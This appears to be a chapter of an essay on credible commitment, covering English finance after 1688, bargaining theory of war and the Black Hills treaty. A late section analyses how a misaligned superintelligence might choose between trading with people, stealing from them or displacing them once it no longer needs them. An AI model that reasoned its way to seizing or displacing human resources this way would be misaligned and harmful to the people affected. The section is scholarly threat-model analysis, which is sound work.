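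Comparing how long rulers last can also hide a real benefit of self-binding. If only weak rulers bind themselves, as Meng's model predicts, they may last no longer than strong rulers who didn't need to. Several studies have found no clear link between institutions and a leader's time in office, but this could be true even if every weak ruler would have fallen without those institutions. A fair test would compare rulers who were equally vulnerable when they took power, but historians can rarely measure that vulnerability except by seeing who fell.

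## Did limits on the Crown make the English state stronger?

The English Crown borrowed little before the revolution of 1688 and enormous sums soon after. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) attribute the increase to the limits Parliament placed on the king. Their article is the best-known application of the theory of commitment to a real state, and critics have disputed nearly every step of its argument.

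### Lending to the Stuarts

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were short of money from the start. People expected a king to live on the income from his own lands and customary dues, and Parliament voted taxes mainly for wars. In 1617 James I received £450,000 and spent £486,000. He and his son Charles I covered such gaps partly by selling Crown land, but each sale reduced the next year's income.

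James and Charles also demanded loans. In 1617 James raised almost £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and insisted that his creditors renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders got their money back only in 1628. The Crown also broke the terms of its loans of 1604, 1611 and 1625, and as a result few people lent to it willingly. When Charles demanded another loan in 1626, he imprisoned leading refusers or conscripted them to serve abroad.

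James I could force people to lend to him, but he still had reason to want their trust, because forced loans raised relatively little. The four between 1603 and 1625 brought in about £385,000 altogether, less than his ordinary revenue for 1617 alone. North and Weingast treat these loans as evidence that the Crown could not borrow at rates it was willing to pay.

The Stuarts broke other promises too. James sold the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, then sold so many more that the price had fallen to £220 by 1622. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt. The law offered little protection because the king could issue proclamations, enforce them through special courts he controlled, and dismiss judges. James and Charles each dismissed a chief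 justice for ruling against the Crown.

Civil war and the execution of Charles I in 1649 did not settle the matter. Charles II, who regained the throne in 1660, suspended repayment of more than a million pounds in 1672. The Crown later rewrote the charters of many towns to control whom they elected. In the mid-1680s these towns elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition party. James II then turned on his own supporters, and they joined the Whigs in removing him. Parliament gave the throne to William III and his wife Mary.

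### Closing the ways out

According to North and Weingast, the settlement that followed closed the main routes by which earlier kings had escaped their promises.

| What the Stuarts could do | What stood in the way after 1688 |
|---|---|
| Change the terms of a loan or a tax on their own | Parliament had to agree |
| Rule by proclamation and enforce it in special courts | Proclamations came under the common law, and the special courts were gone |
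| Dismiss judges who ruled against them | A judge kept his post unless he committed a crime or both houses of Parliament removed him |
| Live on income that Parliament did not control | Parliament limited that income, and only Parliament could raise new taxes |
| Spend money on something other than its stated purpose | Parliament could veto spending and inspect the accounts |

North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to these rules. Parliament had now dethroned two kings, so he had to take the threat of removal seriously. He also had less reason to cheat, because Parliament voted enough tax to pay for the government in return for its new powers. William could now afford the major war he wanted to fight against France.

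Lenders needed protection from Parliament as well as from the king. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to a loan of £1.2 million became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could lend the king nothing more without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest on its old loans, it would have trouble drawing on new ones. Parliament could still repeal all these laws, just as Hobbes's king could repeal his own. North and Weingast argue that the Crown, Lords, Commons and courts could each obstruct a default, and that people with wealth to lose had representatives in Parliament.

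### The money

The organisers of the Bank's first loan feared it would sell slowly. Investors took up a third of it on the first day and the rest within two weeks. North and Weingast's figures, in millions of pounds, show how quickly the debt grew.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1618 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1700 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
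| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

Government debt rose from at most 3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% nine years later. Before the revolution the Crown could borrow only small amounts for short periods, at rates between 6% and 30%, while Holland was borrowing long-term at 4%. The first long-term English loans, in 1693 and early 1694, carried 14% interest. By the end of the 1690s the rate was between 6% and 8%, and in the 1730s it was 3%. Normally a borrower who wants much more money has to pay a higher rate. Because the rate fell while the debt grew, North and Weingast infer that lenders thought their money was much safer.

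North and Weingast argue that England could not have beaten France without its new ability to borrow. In 1690 France was the strongest power in Europe. Louis XIV had bargained with his subjects for more revenue early in his reign, but he made no lasting change to French institutions, and the improvement was temporary. By the 1760s France had lost Canada and Louisiana and was close to bankruptcy. North and Weingast acknowledge research suggesting that the French economy had done almost as well as the English one, but answer that this could not last. The comparison is therefore better evidence that limits on the Crown helped England pay for wars than that they made it richer.

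### Why did interest rates stay high?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, find that Britain was not soon able to borrow about as cheaply as other reliable states, though it should have been if investors trusted the new regime. Interest rates on British debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability, and they rose and fell with Dutch rates. Britain had less debt per person than Holland until about 1780, and it did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

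Part of the long decline in interest rates may have had nothing to do with the revolution. In *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, Sussman finds that the rates paid by London's governing corporation fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, and that most of the fall followed a similar pattern in Amsterdam.

The political scientist Gary Cox defends a revised version of North and Weingast's argument in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012). He replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust, because lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend him less instead of charging him more. In the loan example, suppose the ruler would lose 9 by defaulting. If he borrows 10 at 20% interest, he owes 12 and defaults, and if the lender asks for 14 instead, default becomes even more attractive. But he would repay a loan of 7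 at the same rate, because he would owe only 8.4. If he would lose 13 by defaulting, his promise becomes more credible and he can borrow the full 10, still at 20%.

Cox also separates long-term from short-term debt. Before 1693 nobody would willingly lend to the English Crown long-term, so there is no earlier long-term rate for comparison. In Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, the cost of long-term debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699, as one would expect while lenders were getting to know a new borrower. Short-term rates fell less, from about 10% in the early 1690s to between 7% and 9%.

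This reply preserves North and Weingast's conclusion but weakens one of their two main pieces of evidence. If interest rates are a poor guide to trust, their later fall to 3% doesn't prove much either, and the argument has to depend on how much England borrowed. England wanted to borrow more because it was at war with France for most of the 1690s, but a government's need for money doesn't make people lend it. Charles II also went to war in 1672, the year he stopped paying his creditors.

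### A binding promise of too little money

The historian Anne Murphy thinks lenders' trust declined in the early years of the new regime. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, the opening chapter of a later book by Cox, quotes her as saying that by 1696 faith in Parliament's ability to honour its debts was "significantly eroded".

Cox answers that investors doubted that the government would have the money to pay, not that its promises were binding. Parliament had issued many debts without setting aside enough tax to pay them, or had ranked them behind other debts. The government reliably paid the debts that ranked first and had enough tax set aside. The others piled up until they caused a crisis, which happened twice in the first 25 years after the revolution. On this account, Murphy is right that lenders had lost confidence.

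The distinction would not have reassured lenders, and it reveals a gap in the argument that veto points protect them. In his 2012 article, Cox points out that no one can veto a default if the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little. Repayment then requires a new tax, and either side can cause a default by refusing it.

In the earlier example, adding a second chamber cut the chance of default from 30% to 9%, because both chambers had to vote for default. But if repayment requires a new tax, and each chamber has a 30% chance of refusing it, both agree only 49% of the time. The chance of default is then 51%, so the second chamber makes lenders less safe. Lenders need enough tax revenue set aside in advance, so that they are paid even if neither chamber acts.

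### Did it matter which party was in power?

North and Weingast say that wealth holders gained a veto through Parliament, but different kinds of wealth holders wanted different things. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, points out that most members of both houses were landowners, who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting on the debt. Only about one in seven members of the Commons belonged to the financial interests that lent to the government.

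Stasavage argues that the lenders' place in the Whig party protected them. Whig landowners voted for repayment, and even for higher taxes on land, because they wanted the lenders' support on religious toleration, the war against France and keeping Catholics off the throne. Party leaders maintained this bargain by choosing candidates and punishing members who defied the party. Their Tory opponents disliked the land tax, the growing debt and the Bank of England, which had 30 Whig directors and only 3 Tories between 1694 and 1715.

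In 1710 Queen Anne appointed a Tory ministry, and the Tories won the Commons by a landslide. The Bank's shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. War alone doesn't explain the increase, because England had been fighting since 1702. In 1711 the government was struggling to pay navy debts, and it gave the creditors shares in a new South Sea Company as their only repayment. Interest rates dropped after the Whigs won both houses in 1715, although the return of peace must have helped.

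Stasavage also compares interest rates on long-term government loans from 1690 to 1730. Rates were significantly lower when the Whigs controlled Parliament, even after he adjusts for inflation, the amount borrowed and the general decline in rates. He had few loans to compare, so the events of 1710 are at least as persuasive as the statistics.

They also show how the Crown could remove a veto point. When the Tories won the Commons, the Whigs still had a majority in the Lords and could have blocked hostile laws. Anne ended that majority by creating twelve new Tory peers in 1712.

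Stasavage still accepts that veto points make repayment more likely on average, because lenders' allies have a better chance of holding one of them. From 1701 to 1708 those allies, the Whigs, controlled only the Lords, yet the government borrowed at low rates. He suggests that controlling the Lords was enough because so many government payments went through the Bank, and the Whigs could block any change to its charter.

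In France, a representative assembly might have made default more likely. When Louis XIV died in 1715, leaving the government deep in debt, the Duke of Saint-Simon urged the Regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. He expected it to choose bankruptcy because most of its members would come from the provinces and would rather ruin the king's creditors, who were financiers in Paris, than pay higher taxes. The Regent defaulted without calling the assembly, so this prediction was never tested, but Saint-Simon was a well-informed observer.

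The Regent of France let the Scottish financier John Law found a national bank in 1716. Law had argued that an absolute prince who knew how to govern could borrow more cheaply than a limited one. But Law depended on the Regent's favour, and his bank issued far too many notes, some of which the Regent handed out to courtiers. Prices in Paris rose by 70% in about a year, which wiped out much of the real value of the government's debts. The bank collapsed in 1720. The Bank of England's privileges were safer because the king could not cancel them on his own.

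### Were the rules new?

Pincus and Robinson (2011) argue in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* that the revolution changed who held power in practice but introduced few new constitutional rules.

Pincus and Robinson check North and Weingast's list against the documents. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 called for frequent parliaments, but a fourteenth-century statute had already called for one every year. Parliament had inspected royal accounts in the 1620s, 1640s and 1660s, and had abolished the main special courts in 1641. Kings had already learned that they could be removed when Charles I was executed forty years earlier. Pincus and Robinson also doubt that government became more predictable, since there were six failed rebellions between 1692 and 1722 as well as a civil war in 1715.

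They agree that the revolution brought important changes. Parliament has met every year since 1689. Its sessions soon lasted 112 days on average, nearly twice as long as before, and passed more than twice as many laws. In their view, growing trade had already shifted wealth and power towards merchants and towns, and the revolution brought to power Whig ministers who planned to modernise the economy. They think the revolution mattered for the economy because of these ministers, not because promises became more credible.

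Lenders care little whether a limit is written down, as long as it holds. William needed money, so he had to call Parliament every year whatever the Declaration said. The objection matters more to anyone who hopes to repeat England's success by copying its constitution, because a king with plenty of his own income could have accepted the same Declaration and seldom called Parliament.

### Cox's three reforms

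Cox accepts that many of the rules North and Weingast list had precedents, but he thinks they and their critics overlooked the three rules that mattered most: time limits on taxes, Parliament's control of new borrowing, and ministers' responsibility to Parliament.

Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, and later for periods of one to five years. Cox measures how much this strengthened Parliament. If a king has a permanent income of P and another income of T that Parliament can end in n years, and he discounts the future at a rate r, the threat to end it is worth

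T/(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

as a share of his total yearly income. William had about £0.69 million of permanent income and £2.21 million that could lapse within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, Parliament's threat was worth 69% of his income. The figure for James was 7%.

Parliament could not have controlled William so tightly if he had been free to borrow the money it refused him. He resisted sharing control of the debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire. Loans authorised by Parliament equalled only about 5% of the Crown's yearly income under Charles II and James II, compared with 75% in the first years of William's reign. The war doesn't fully explain the increase, because the figure was still 46% in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended.

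Cox regards the third reform as the greatest. Parliament needed a way to punish the misuse of money. Removing the king was dangerous, and cutting off funds in wartime might lose the war, so neither threat was very credible. Under the reform, the king would act only on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. Losing a minister hurt the king much less than losing his revenue, so Parliament seldom had to carry out the threat.

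Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. The state had no long-term debt until 1693, but it owed £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Private investors also became more willing to build under rights granted by Parliament. They completed about as much work on roads and rivers between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before the revolution.

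These figures are good evidence of a sudden change, but they don't show that ministerial responsibility caused it. Tax receipts had doubled by 1695. Cox treats the forced resignation of the Earl of Sunderland in 1697 as a turning point in the development of ministerial responsibility, and ministers didn't gain the sole right to propose new spending until 1706. The time limits came first and better explain the increase in receipts, although the war must also have made Parliament more generous.

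Cox makes a narrower claim than North and Weingast about private property. Studies find that the return on land and other property did not fall after 1688, though it should have if owners had felt much safer. Cox replies that the Stuarts mainly threatened Parliament's rights, and that ordinary property had long been fairly secure. The revolution made a difference where the Crown itself was a party to the bargain, as with taxes, loans and the right to build a road.

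### A king who borrowed without a parliament's permission

Kings with far fewer limits could also borrow on a large scale. In the early 1690s, according to figures cited by Cox, France was offering 5% on long-term loans while England paid 10% on short-term ones. The long-term debt of Castile, Spain's largest kingdom, grew from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600. At both dates, the debt was about six times the Crown's yearly revenue. England's debt in 1688 was only about half a year's revenue.

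Lenders had to judge whether a king could repay as well as whether he was willing to. The king of Castile owned gold and silver mines in the New World, could raise various taxes himself, and could get his parliament, the Cortes, to raise others. Between 1504 and 1598 the crown's yearly revenue grew from 847,000 ducats to 13 million. The king could still refuse to repay, and Philip II stopped payments to his bankers more than once, but investors could see where the money would come from. The Stuarts could also refuse to repay, but they lacked the power to raise the taxes that repayment required.

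The limits on the English Crown increased its borrowing in two ways. They made the government's promises harder to break, and they made Parliament willing to vote the taxes that paid for those promises. Both changes happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the English figures how much each contributed. A ruler with enough revenue can borrow heavily without the kind of veto that Parliament gained, as happened in Castile.

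### Did the Crown bind itself?

North and Weingast write that the reforms were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown". James II didn't agree to any of them, and he lost his throne. William accepted limits as a condition of ruling, but he tried to keep them loose. For example, he wanted the customs duties for life, but Parliament refused. The agreement of 1693 comes closest to self-binding, because William gave up his freedom to borrow alone in return for much larger loans. Even then, he agreed only when he was desperate for money, much as the rulers in Meng's model share power only when they are weak.

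Parliament has a better claim than the Crown to have bound itself. Once it controlled taxation, it could have used that power to cheat lenders, as the Stuarts had. Instead it set taxes aside years in advance and let a private bank handle the government's loans. But many of the Whigs who supported these measures were lenders or their allies, and they were also restraining the Tories who might govern next.

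The limits increased the state's power but reduced the king's. The state could raise three times as much tax as before and fight France on equal terms, while the king gradually lost control over spending, borrowing and the choice of his own ministers. As Cox puts it, "The Crown got its money but the price was power." William may have thought this a good bargain, since he got the war he wanted.

England is thus good evidence that limits can help a powerful agent get what others are free to refuse, provided that the people who enforce the limits would lose if the agent broke them. It doesn't do much to show that such agents will choose to be limited. North and Weingast think the early opposition to the Stuarts would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. A stronger king could have kept his freedom to break promises, even if giving it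 up would have let him borrow more.

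## What changes when one side is overwhelmingly stronger?

Even a very strong English king needed his subjects. Charles I could imprison a merchant who refused him a loan, but he could not have run the merchant's business himself. The harvest model also assumes that the ruler needs his subjects, which is why a ruler who can take everything (p = 1) gains so much by binding himself. A ruler who could farm the land without his subjects would have a second kind of strength, in addition to the power to take from them.

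### What the weak can withhold

By binding himself, a ruler can obtain effort, investment, information and non-resistance, all of which are hard to get by force.

An overseer can force workers to carry stones because he can see whether the stones move, but he can't easily force them to design a better crane because he doesn't know what they might have thought of. To get this second kind of effort, a ruler has to leave the workers a share of what they produce. Their effort stops being worth that share once he can do the work himself, or have machines do it, for less.

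Investment is similar. A ruler who can plant his own orchards, or who only wants the fruit already hanging, doesn't need a farmer's confidence.

The ruler also needs what people know, such as where the ore lies or which bridge is about to fall, and frightened people tend to tell him what they think he wants to hear. He stops needing them once they have told him or he can find out for himself, so a guide who has only a map to offer has reason to ask for payment before handing it over.

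People can hide grain, sabotage machines or fight, and a ruler they trust spends less on guarding against them. That saving shrinks as force becomes less expensive. A ruler may also have to fund a conquest only once, whereas keeping a promise to share the harvest means giving up part of it every year.

### When the ruler can do without his subjects

All of this affects the ruler's outside option, r, which is what he earns each year without his subjects' cooperation. Suppose he can seize the whole harvest, and can also evict his subjects and farm their land with machines. Then r is his yearly income from farming with machines, after paying for the machines and guards.

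If he binds himself to take half the harvest, he gets 0.25 a year, as before. If he doesn't, nobody plants, so he takes the land and gets r. Binding is therefore worth 0.25 − r a year to him, and nothing once r reaches 0.25. If r is 0.26, he evicts everyone to gain 0.01, even though his subjects lose the 0.125 they would have had under the promise.

The threshold depends on how he taxes. If he charged a fixed rent instead of a share, his subjects would keep everything above the rent, so they would work harder and he could collect almost 0.5. Binding himself would then benefit him as long as r was below 0.5. A better tax raises the threshold, but a ruler with a good enough outside option will still evict his subjects.

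A ruler who is not bound may keep his promise to take half for the sake of his reputation. If he breaks it, he seizes a harvest of 0.5 once and earns r a year from then on. He keeps it if

0.25/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5 + δr/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(2 − 4r).

| Outside option (r) | Yearly value of binding | Lowest δ at which reputation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
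| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0 | No δ below 1 |

In the earlier version of the model, a ruler who could take more needed less patience to keep his word, because he lost more when his subjects distrusted him. Being able to do without his subjects has the opposite effect, because he then loses less from their distrust. An overwhelmingly strong agent is likely to have both abilities, and once r reaches 0.25, how much he would lose if his subjects stopped working no longer matters.

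A ruler's patience can even harm his subjects. Suppose evicting them would earn him 0.30 a year but would first cost him 0.5 in fighting and machinery. With a δ of 0.8, sharing the harvest for ever is worth 1.25 to him and eviction is worth 1, so he leaves them alone. With a δ of 0.95, sharing is worth 5 and eviction 5.5, so he evicts them, because he now values the later gains enough to justify the initial cost.

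### Fighting before it is too late

People who can resist today may foresee that they won't be able to tomorrow. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains how this can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, when a declining state can't trust a rising one.

Countries A and B have a pie of size 1 to divide today and another tomorrow, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. B would win with a probability of 0.7 today but only 0.1 tomorrow, because A is growing stronger. War would reduce B's payoff by 0.15 today or 0.05 tomorrow.

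If B fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.15, or 1.25. If it waits, a war tomorrow will be worth only 0.1 − 0.05, or 0.05, so A will offer B no more than that tomorrow. Even if A gives B all of today's pie, B ends up with only 1.05, so it attacks today.

Suppose instead that A could bind itself to give B 0.3 tomorrow. B would then get 1.3 by keeping the peace. A would get nothing today and 0.7 tomorrow, which is more than the 0.6 it could expect from a war before subtracting its own costs. A would make this promise, but it cannot secure peace now because B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

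B fears what Fearon says a declining state fears, which is the peace it will have to accept later. It has not misjudged A and isn't afraid that A will attack. A longer future would not necessarily help, either. Fearon compares the problem of surprise attack to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can threaten to stop cooperating after being shot. Reputation restrains the ruler in the harvest model only because his subjects can still refuse to plant the next year.

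Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derives a general condition for such breakdowns. Costly conflict is certain if one side's payoff from using force grows in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If A's costs of war in the example equal B's, peace today saves 0.30. A's payoff from war rises by 0.40, from 0.45 today to 0.85 tomorrow, so bargaining fails. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, where a group with a brief chance to seize power takes it because the other side's concessions will not last.

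If the change were slower and B's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, A could keep the peace with ordinary offers. Powell admits in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the shift his condition requires may seem implausibly large, since a country that is losing ground can spend more on arms. Rapid progress in AI might produce a shift that arms spending could not offset. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. It concludes that there is a significant risk of the state's rivals attacking first.

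Powell adds that outsiders can help by increasing what the rising side can hand over immediately. If a third country lent A 0.25 to give to B today, B would get 1.3 and keep the peace, and A could repay the loan out of its 0.95 tomorrow. But the third country would have to believe that A would repay.

### Would a superintelligence trade or steal?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks how a superintelligence would treat people if it cared nothing for their welfare. Thompson imagines one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson then takes away people's protections one by one.

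At first, human governments can still punish the AI. It will trade if punishment would leave it worse off than paying for the zinc and people would really punish it. If people lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it, the threat is credible. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, and the AI will steal.

Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs are nearby and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can steal everything, which earns it S once and s a year after people have left. Or it can skim a smaller amount, T, every year, and people will stay. Skimming is at least as good if

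δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, this requires δ to be at least 0.5. The threat to leave works only if the rival would take less than the local AI. Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent, but people would have nowhere to go if the AIs colluded.

An AI without rivals resembles Olson's stationary bandit. People can't escape it, but its encompassing interest gives it a reason not to take everything. The same inequality applies, where T is the yearly tax and s is what the AI can take each year from people who no longer have a reason to work. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could live forever may expect another AI to replace it next year, which would lower its δ just as the risk of a coup lowers a king's.

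Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would steal instead of taxing. The warning matters only if an AI can become powerful despite being short-sighted.

In the bleakest case, the AI deals with people only once. It would steal any surplus it found, so people make only what they need to live on. If it wants more, it has to pay before they start work. It does so if

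β ≥ I/E,

where E is the value of the trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is a discount factor for the time between payment and delivery. With an E of 5 and an I of 3, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

Payment in advance reverses the loan example by making the strong side the lender. People can be trusted to repay because the AI could take what little they have if they didn't. However, Thompson's model doesn't let the AI take its payment back after the zinc arrives. That omission would matter if the AI paid in machines, which it could take back, but not if it paid in food that people had already eaten.

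Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires sanctions, exit and patience all to fail at once. Even a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people intended, might choose to limit its own options. It could adopt a fixed tax schedule, a procedure it must follow before taking anything, or a cap on its share. It would gain overall if people then produced enough extra zinc.

The harvest model supports this motive for an AI that needs people. But an AI that people already trusted to take only half would gain nothing by binding itself to do so. Binding helps an AI that is too impatient for people to trust, which is the kind Thompson expects to steal. Thompson also doesn't explain what would hold the AI to its tax schedule once nobody could punish it. People would also have to be able to check that the limit was real.

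### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Thompson's condition for taxing instead of stealing is the same as the one for the ruler's reputation. With S = 0.5, T = 0.25 and s = r, it becomes δ ≥ 1/(2 − 4r). Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, so enough patience always satisfies the condition. This assumption is reasonable if s is only what the AI can take from discouraged people. But the AI might also take over their mines, and if it could earn more than T by running them itself, no amount of patience would make it leave the mines alone.

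If the AI could manage without people, they would gain little by threatening to leave or to stop producing. Sanctions could still work, since they don't depend on the AI needing anything from people. A good outside option for the AI is therefore a fourth condition to add to Thompson's three, and it can make both exit and patience ineffective.

Thompson expects the AI to need people because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI might be the best zinc miner, but its computing power could be worth more in designing spacecraft. It would then do better to leave the mining to people.

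The principle of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other. It assumes that each side keeps its own land, mines and energy, but an overwhelmingly strong agent doesn't have to let the weaker side keep them. Suppose a mine, together with the farm that feeds its miners, produces 10 a year, of which the AI takes 5. With the same land and energy, the AI's machines would produce 20. If the machines cost 16 to build, run and supervise, the AI would earn only 4 and would leave the miners alone. If they cost 12, it would earn 8 and would evict the miners. The miners might have a comparative advantage in mining in both cases.

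Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to think r is low while computing power is scarce. It is a weaker reason if the AI can build more computers, or simple machines that need little supervision.

Even with peaceful trade, people might not earn enough to live on. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more AI raises wages if AI and labour complement each other, but lowers them if AI is a close enough substitute. In the limiting case, where one unit of AI replaces φ units of labour, renting it costs φ times the wage. If it replaces 100 workers and rents for 1,000 a year, each worker can earn only 10 a year, even if food costs more than that.

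People's usefulness may also decline over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human comparative advantage is increasingly limited to two shrinking areas, physical tasks and work whose results are hard to measure. It calls even people's advantage in wholly unfamiliar situations "strictly provisional". If that is right, r will rise.

A rise in power that everyone can foresee destroys trust before it happens. If a ruler is sure to evict his subjects in ten years, they can't trust him now, for the same reason that lenders won't lend when everyone knows which year of lending will be the last.

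The ruler could still bind himself, but he might not want to do so permanently. Suppose r is 0.1 for the next ten years and 0.4 afterwards, and his δ is 0.95. Binding himself permanently is worth 5.0 to him, never binding himself is worth 5.6, and binding himself for ten years and then evicting everyone is worth 6.8. With a δ of 0.9, permanent binding is worth more to him than none (2.5 against 2.0), but the ten-year limit is still best, at 3.0. An agent that expects to outgrow its partners therefore has reason to offer a limit that expires. If its partners can still fight, they have the same reason as country B to do so before the limit expires.

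### The treaty for the Black Hills

The United States made hundreds of agreements with Native American nations while its strength relative to theirs was changing. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the colonising powers at first used treaties because they could not defeat these nations by force. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and treaties became a way to acquire land from people who rarely had any choice but to sell.

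The Sioux could still bargain with the US government in 1868. They had attacked Fort Phil Kearny, in what is now Wyoming, so persistently that the government agreed to abandon it. North Dakota Studies' *The Treaties of Fort Laramie, 1851 & 1868* describes how the government also promised to close the Bozeman Trail and the forts along it. In return for peace and other lands, the treaty reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills. No later sale of this land would be valid unless three-quarters of adult Sioux men signed it.

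According to the Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (reproduced by FindLaw), the army at first kept prospectors out of the Black Hills. In 1875 a government commission offered $6 million for the land, but Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and refused to sell for less than $70 million. That November, President Grant secretly decided that the army would stop keeping miners out.

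The government next ordered Sioux hunters to return to their reservation by the end of January 1876. Winter weather made this impossible, but the government sent the army against those who stayed out. The Sioux defeated General Custer at the Little Bighorn in June, but the victory was short-lived. The army took weapons and horses from those who surrendered, leaving them dependent on government rations. In August Congress voted to end the rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed the new agreement, and Congress made it law in 1877 anyway.

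In the model's terms, gold had increased what the United States could earn from the land without the Sioux. The United States then took their horses and weapons, which reduced the value of their non-resistance. The Sioux had no way to enforce the three-quarters rule, although it looked like a veto point. They could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920.

In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million to the Sioux, with interest from 1877, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Sioux did not get the land back and have refused the money. *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports guesses that the fund has earned more than $1 billion in interest.

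The terms of treaties beyond the Black Hills case also followed the balance of strength. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) describes a computer analysis of the wording of about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911. The agreements became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. A reform in 1871 that took treaty-making away from the president made little difference. Spirling measured what the agreements demanded, not whether the government kept them, so the results are mainly evidence about what the United States had to offer to get consent.

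The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied when white settlers and Native Americans chose to fight. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, they found that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. They link the change to the standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The growing number of settlers must also have contributed, since it increased demand for land in the same decades.

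### What can still restrain the strong side?

Rivals can protect weak people by giving them somewhere to go. This helps only if they can take what the strong side wants with them, so it can protect skilled workers but not the owners of a gold mine. Rivals may also value the weak as allies. The early United States had little money and no large army, and it worried that Native nations would side with a European power. This gave it another reason to buy land instead of seizing it.

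But rivalry can also make a promise harder to keep. If one ruler earns 0.30 by evicting his subjects while his neighbour honours a promise and earns 0.25, the neighbour may eventually lose a war to him.

Third parties can restrain a ruler who no longer needs the people he made his promise to. Suppose he could earn 0.30 by evicting his subjects, enough that his reputation with them alone would never stop him. He also earns 0.2 a year from trade with foreigners, who will stop dealing with him from the following year if he breaks his word. He then keeps his promise if his δ is at least 0.625. Merchant guilds protected their members in a similar way, by responding as a group when one member was wronged.

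This works only if the foreigners see the breach and take it as a warning about how the ruler will treat them. They may decide that he cheats only people unlike themselves, just as Myerson's courtiers may not mind if their leader cheats outsiders. The ruler must also need the foreigners, whereas an agent that is overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else doesn't need any of its trading partners.

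A strong state may also be less willing to give way when others are watching. Fearon notes that a state may fight a damaging war over a minor dispute because concessions would encourage others to make demands. A small nation may likewise fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue, as he suggests the Finns and Chechens did. Such a reputation makes conquest less attractive, but the small nation has to survive to benefit from it.

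A third possibility is a limit that the strong side accepted while it was weaker. The constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes dates from 1791, and it eventually cost the government money after the treaty of 1868 had failed to restrain it. The rule probably lasted because it also protected millions of other property owners, who would have objected if the government had abolished it, whereas the treaty's three-quarters rule protected only the Sioux.

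In Fearon's problem, country A could give B some power today instead of a promise about tomorrow. Suppose A hands over a fortress that keeps B's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.35 rather than 0.1. A war tomorrow would then be worth 0.30 to B, so A would have to offer it that much. If B kept the peace, it would get 1.3 and A would get 0.7, the same as under the binding promise. Meng's ruler does the same when he gives his rival an office.

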